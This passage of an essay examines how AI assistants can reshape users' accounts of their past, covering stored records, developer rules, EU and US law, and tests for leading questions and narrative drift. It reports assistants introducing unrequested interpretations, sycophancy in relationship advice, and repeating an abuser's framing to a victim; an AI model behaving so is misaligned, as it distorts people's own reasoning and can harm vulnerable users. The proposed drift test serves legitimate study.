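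This version takes longer, and she might find it cold. If she rated both conversations right afterwards, she might well prefer the first. The second also depends on her giving a fair account. If she had left out the apology from the start, asking about a message would not have brought it up.

### When the record is the problem

A person's first account of an event may be wrong. A woman whose husband shouts at her might write in May that she provoked him. Two years later, she has left him and sees that he was frightening her into apologising. If her assistant then reminds her that in May she said it was her fault, it repeats his version of events to her at a time when that could do serious harm.

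To recover, people often need to change the story they tell about their past, such as by deciding that a failed business was a lesson rather than proof of a flaw in their character. Forgetting can help too, and few people would want a perfect transcript of everything they said during a divorce. Letting a person's earlier view override their later one raises the same problem for records as it did for ratings.

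This objection seems right about records that an assistant brings up unasked, but less convincing about records that a person can consult. The woman who left her husband might one day want to read what she wrote in May, perhaps to see how much he had persuaded her to believe. A reasonable default would be to keep the first account but show it only when the user asks for it or when the assistant is about to repeat a version that differs from it, since the assistant would otherwise spread the change.

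The record's wording also matters. "In May you felt that it was your fault" is accurate, but "It was your fault", stored as a fact about her, is not. Separating facts from interpretations would help, because the record could keep "he shouted" as a fact and the blame as a dated opinion.

Users should also be able to delete the record, even though this can remove the only evidence that an assistant changed their story. A person who knowingly deletes it is at least deciding for themselves, and a record they couldn't delete would be dangerous for someone whose partner reads their phone.

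### What developers' rules cover

Developers already publish rules against manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, prohibits the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. It also prohibits sycophancy. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 rules out influence that bypasses people's reasoning and asks Claude to protect their ability to think for themselves.

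Unintended reframing is hard to place under these rules. An assistant that suggests lifelong abandonment because training rewarded sympathetic replies isn't pursuing an agenda. The rule against sycophancy would apply if the woman had hinted at the idea and the assistant had agreed, but here the assistant raised it first. Anthropic's constitution treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, but an assistant could comfortably say, "I suggested that your brother has a pattern of leaving." The broader aim of protecting people's own thinking does cover the case.

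A few months after publishing the constitution, Anthropic still found sycophancy in a quarter of the conversations in which people asked Claude for relationship guidance.

### What the laws cover

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Under its main clause on the subject, a case has to meet several conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
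- The aim *or the effect* is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" could cover some unintended influence, and the Act's preamble says the harm need not be intended. But "purposefully" leaves room to argue that a habit a model picked up in training doesn't count. The larger obstacle is that the ban concerns decisions and significant harm. It would not apply if the woman only came to remember her brother less fondly, because that isn't a decision. Cutting him off is one, but she would still have to show that the assistant's techniques caused it and that the harm was significant. A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's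 social or economic situation. It could matter for people with dementia, but it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

American state laws on AI therapy mainly regulate who may offer it and what they must disclose. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals and forbids them to let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. A Nevada law from the same year bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies do with users' data.

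None of these three laws sets a standard for how an assistant should discuss a user's past. An ordinary chatbot that helps someone think about a family dinner probably isn't offering therapy in the legal sense, and neither is a journaling app that makes no medical claims. The laws might push people from supervised therapy products towards general assistants, though no evidence discussed here shows this has happened.

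### Tests for leading questions and drift

The published tests for leading questions are designed for AI systems that conduct research interviews. *SparkMe* (2026) defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains presuppositions or evaluates the person's answer. This rule is sensible for a researcher but too strict for an assistant, because even "that sounds annoying" is an evaluation. A test for assistants would have to distinguish sympathizing with a feeling the user has expressed from suggesting a new one.

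Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, count leading questions as part of a larger assessment of AI interviewers. The interviewers talk to participants simulated by a language model. To check whether the simulations predict real interviews, the team ran 15 studies with 450 people in total. Simulated and real results were highly correlated, averaging 0.86 across 12 measures. The topics were weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI at work, so at least some of the interviews were personal.

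These tests cover single interviews and don't track how an account changes from one week to the next. Tests of stored memory check whether a model answers correctly or resists an invented recollection, but they don't track these changes either. There seems to be no standard published test for such narrative drift.

A developer could adapt Ivey and colleagues' simulation fairly easily. Each simulated participant has 200 written memories and recalls up to five at a time, with some random error to imitate forgetting. They could give a simulated woman memories of the quiet door and the apology, have her discuss the dinner with an assistant ten times, and check after each conversation whether the assistant's notes still included both details. The test could also count how often the assistant introduced an interpretation and later attributed it to her. It would detect changes in the assistant's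 version of the story but not in a person's memory, because the simulated woman's memories stay the same whatever the assistant tells her.
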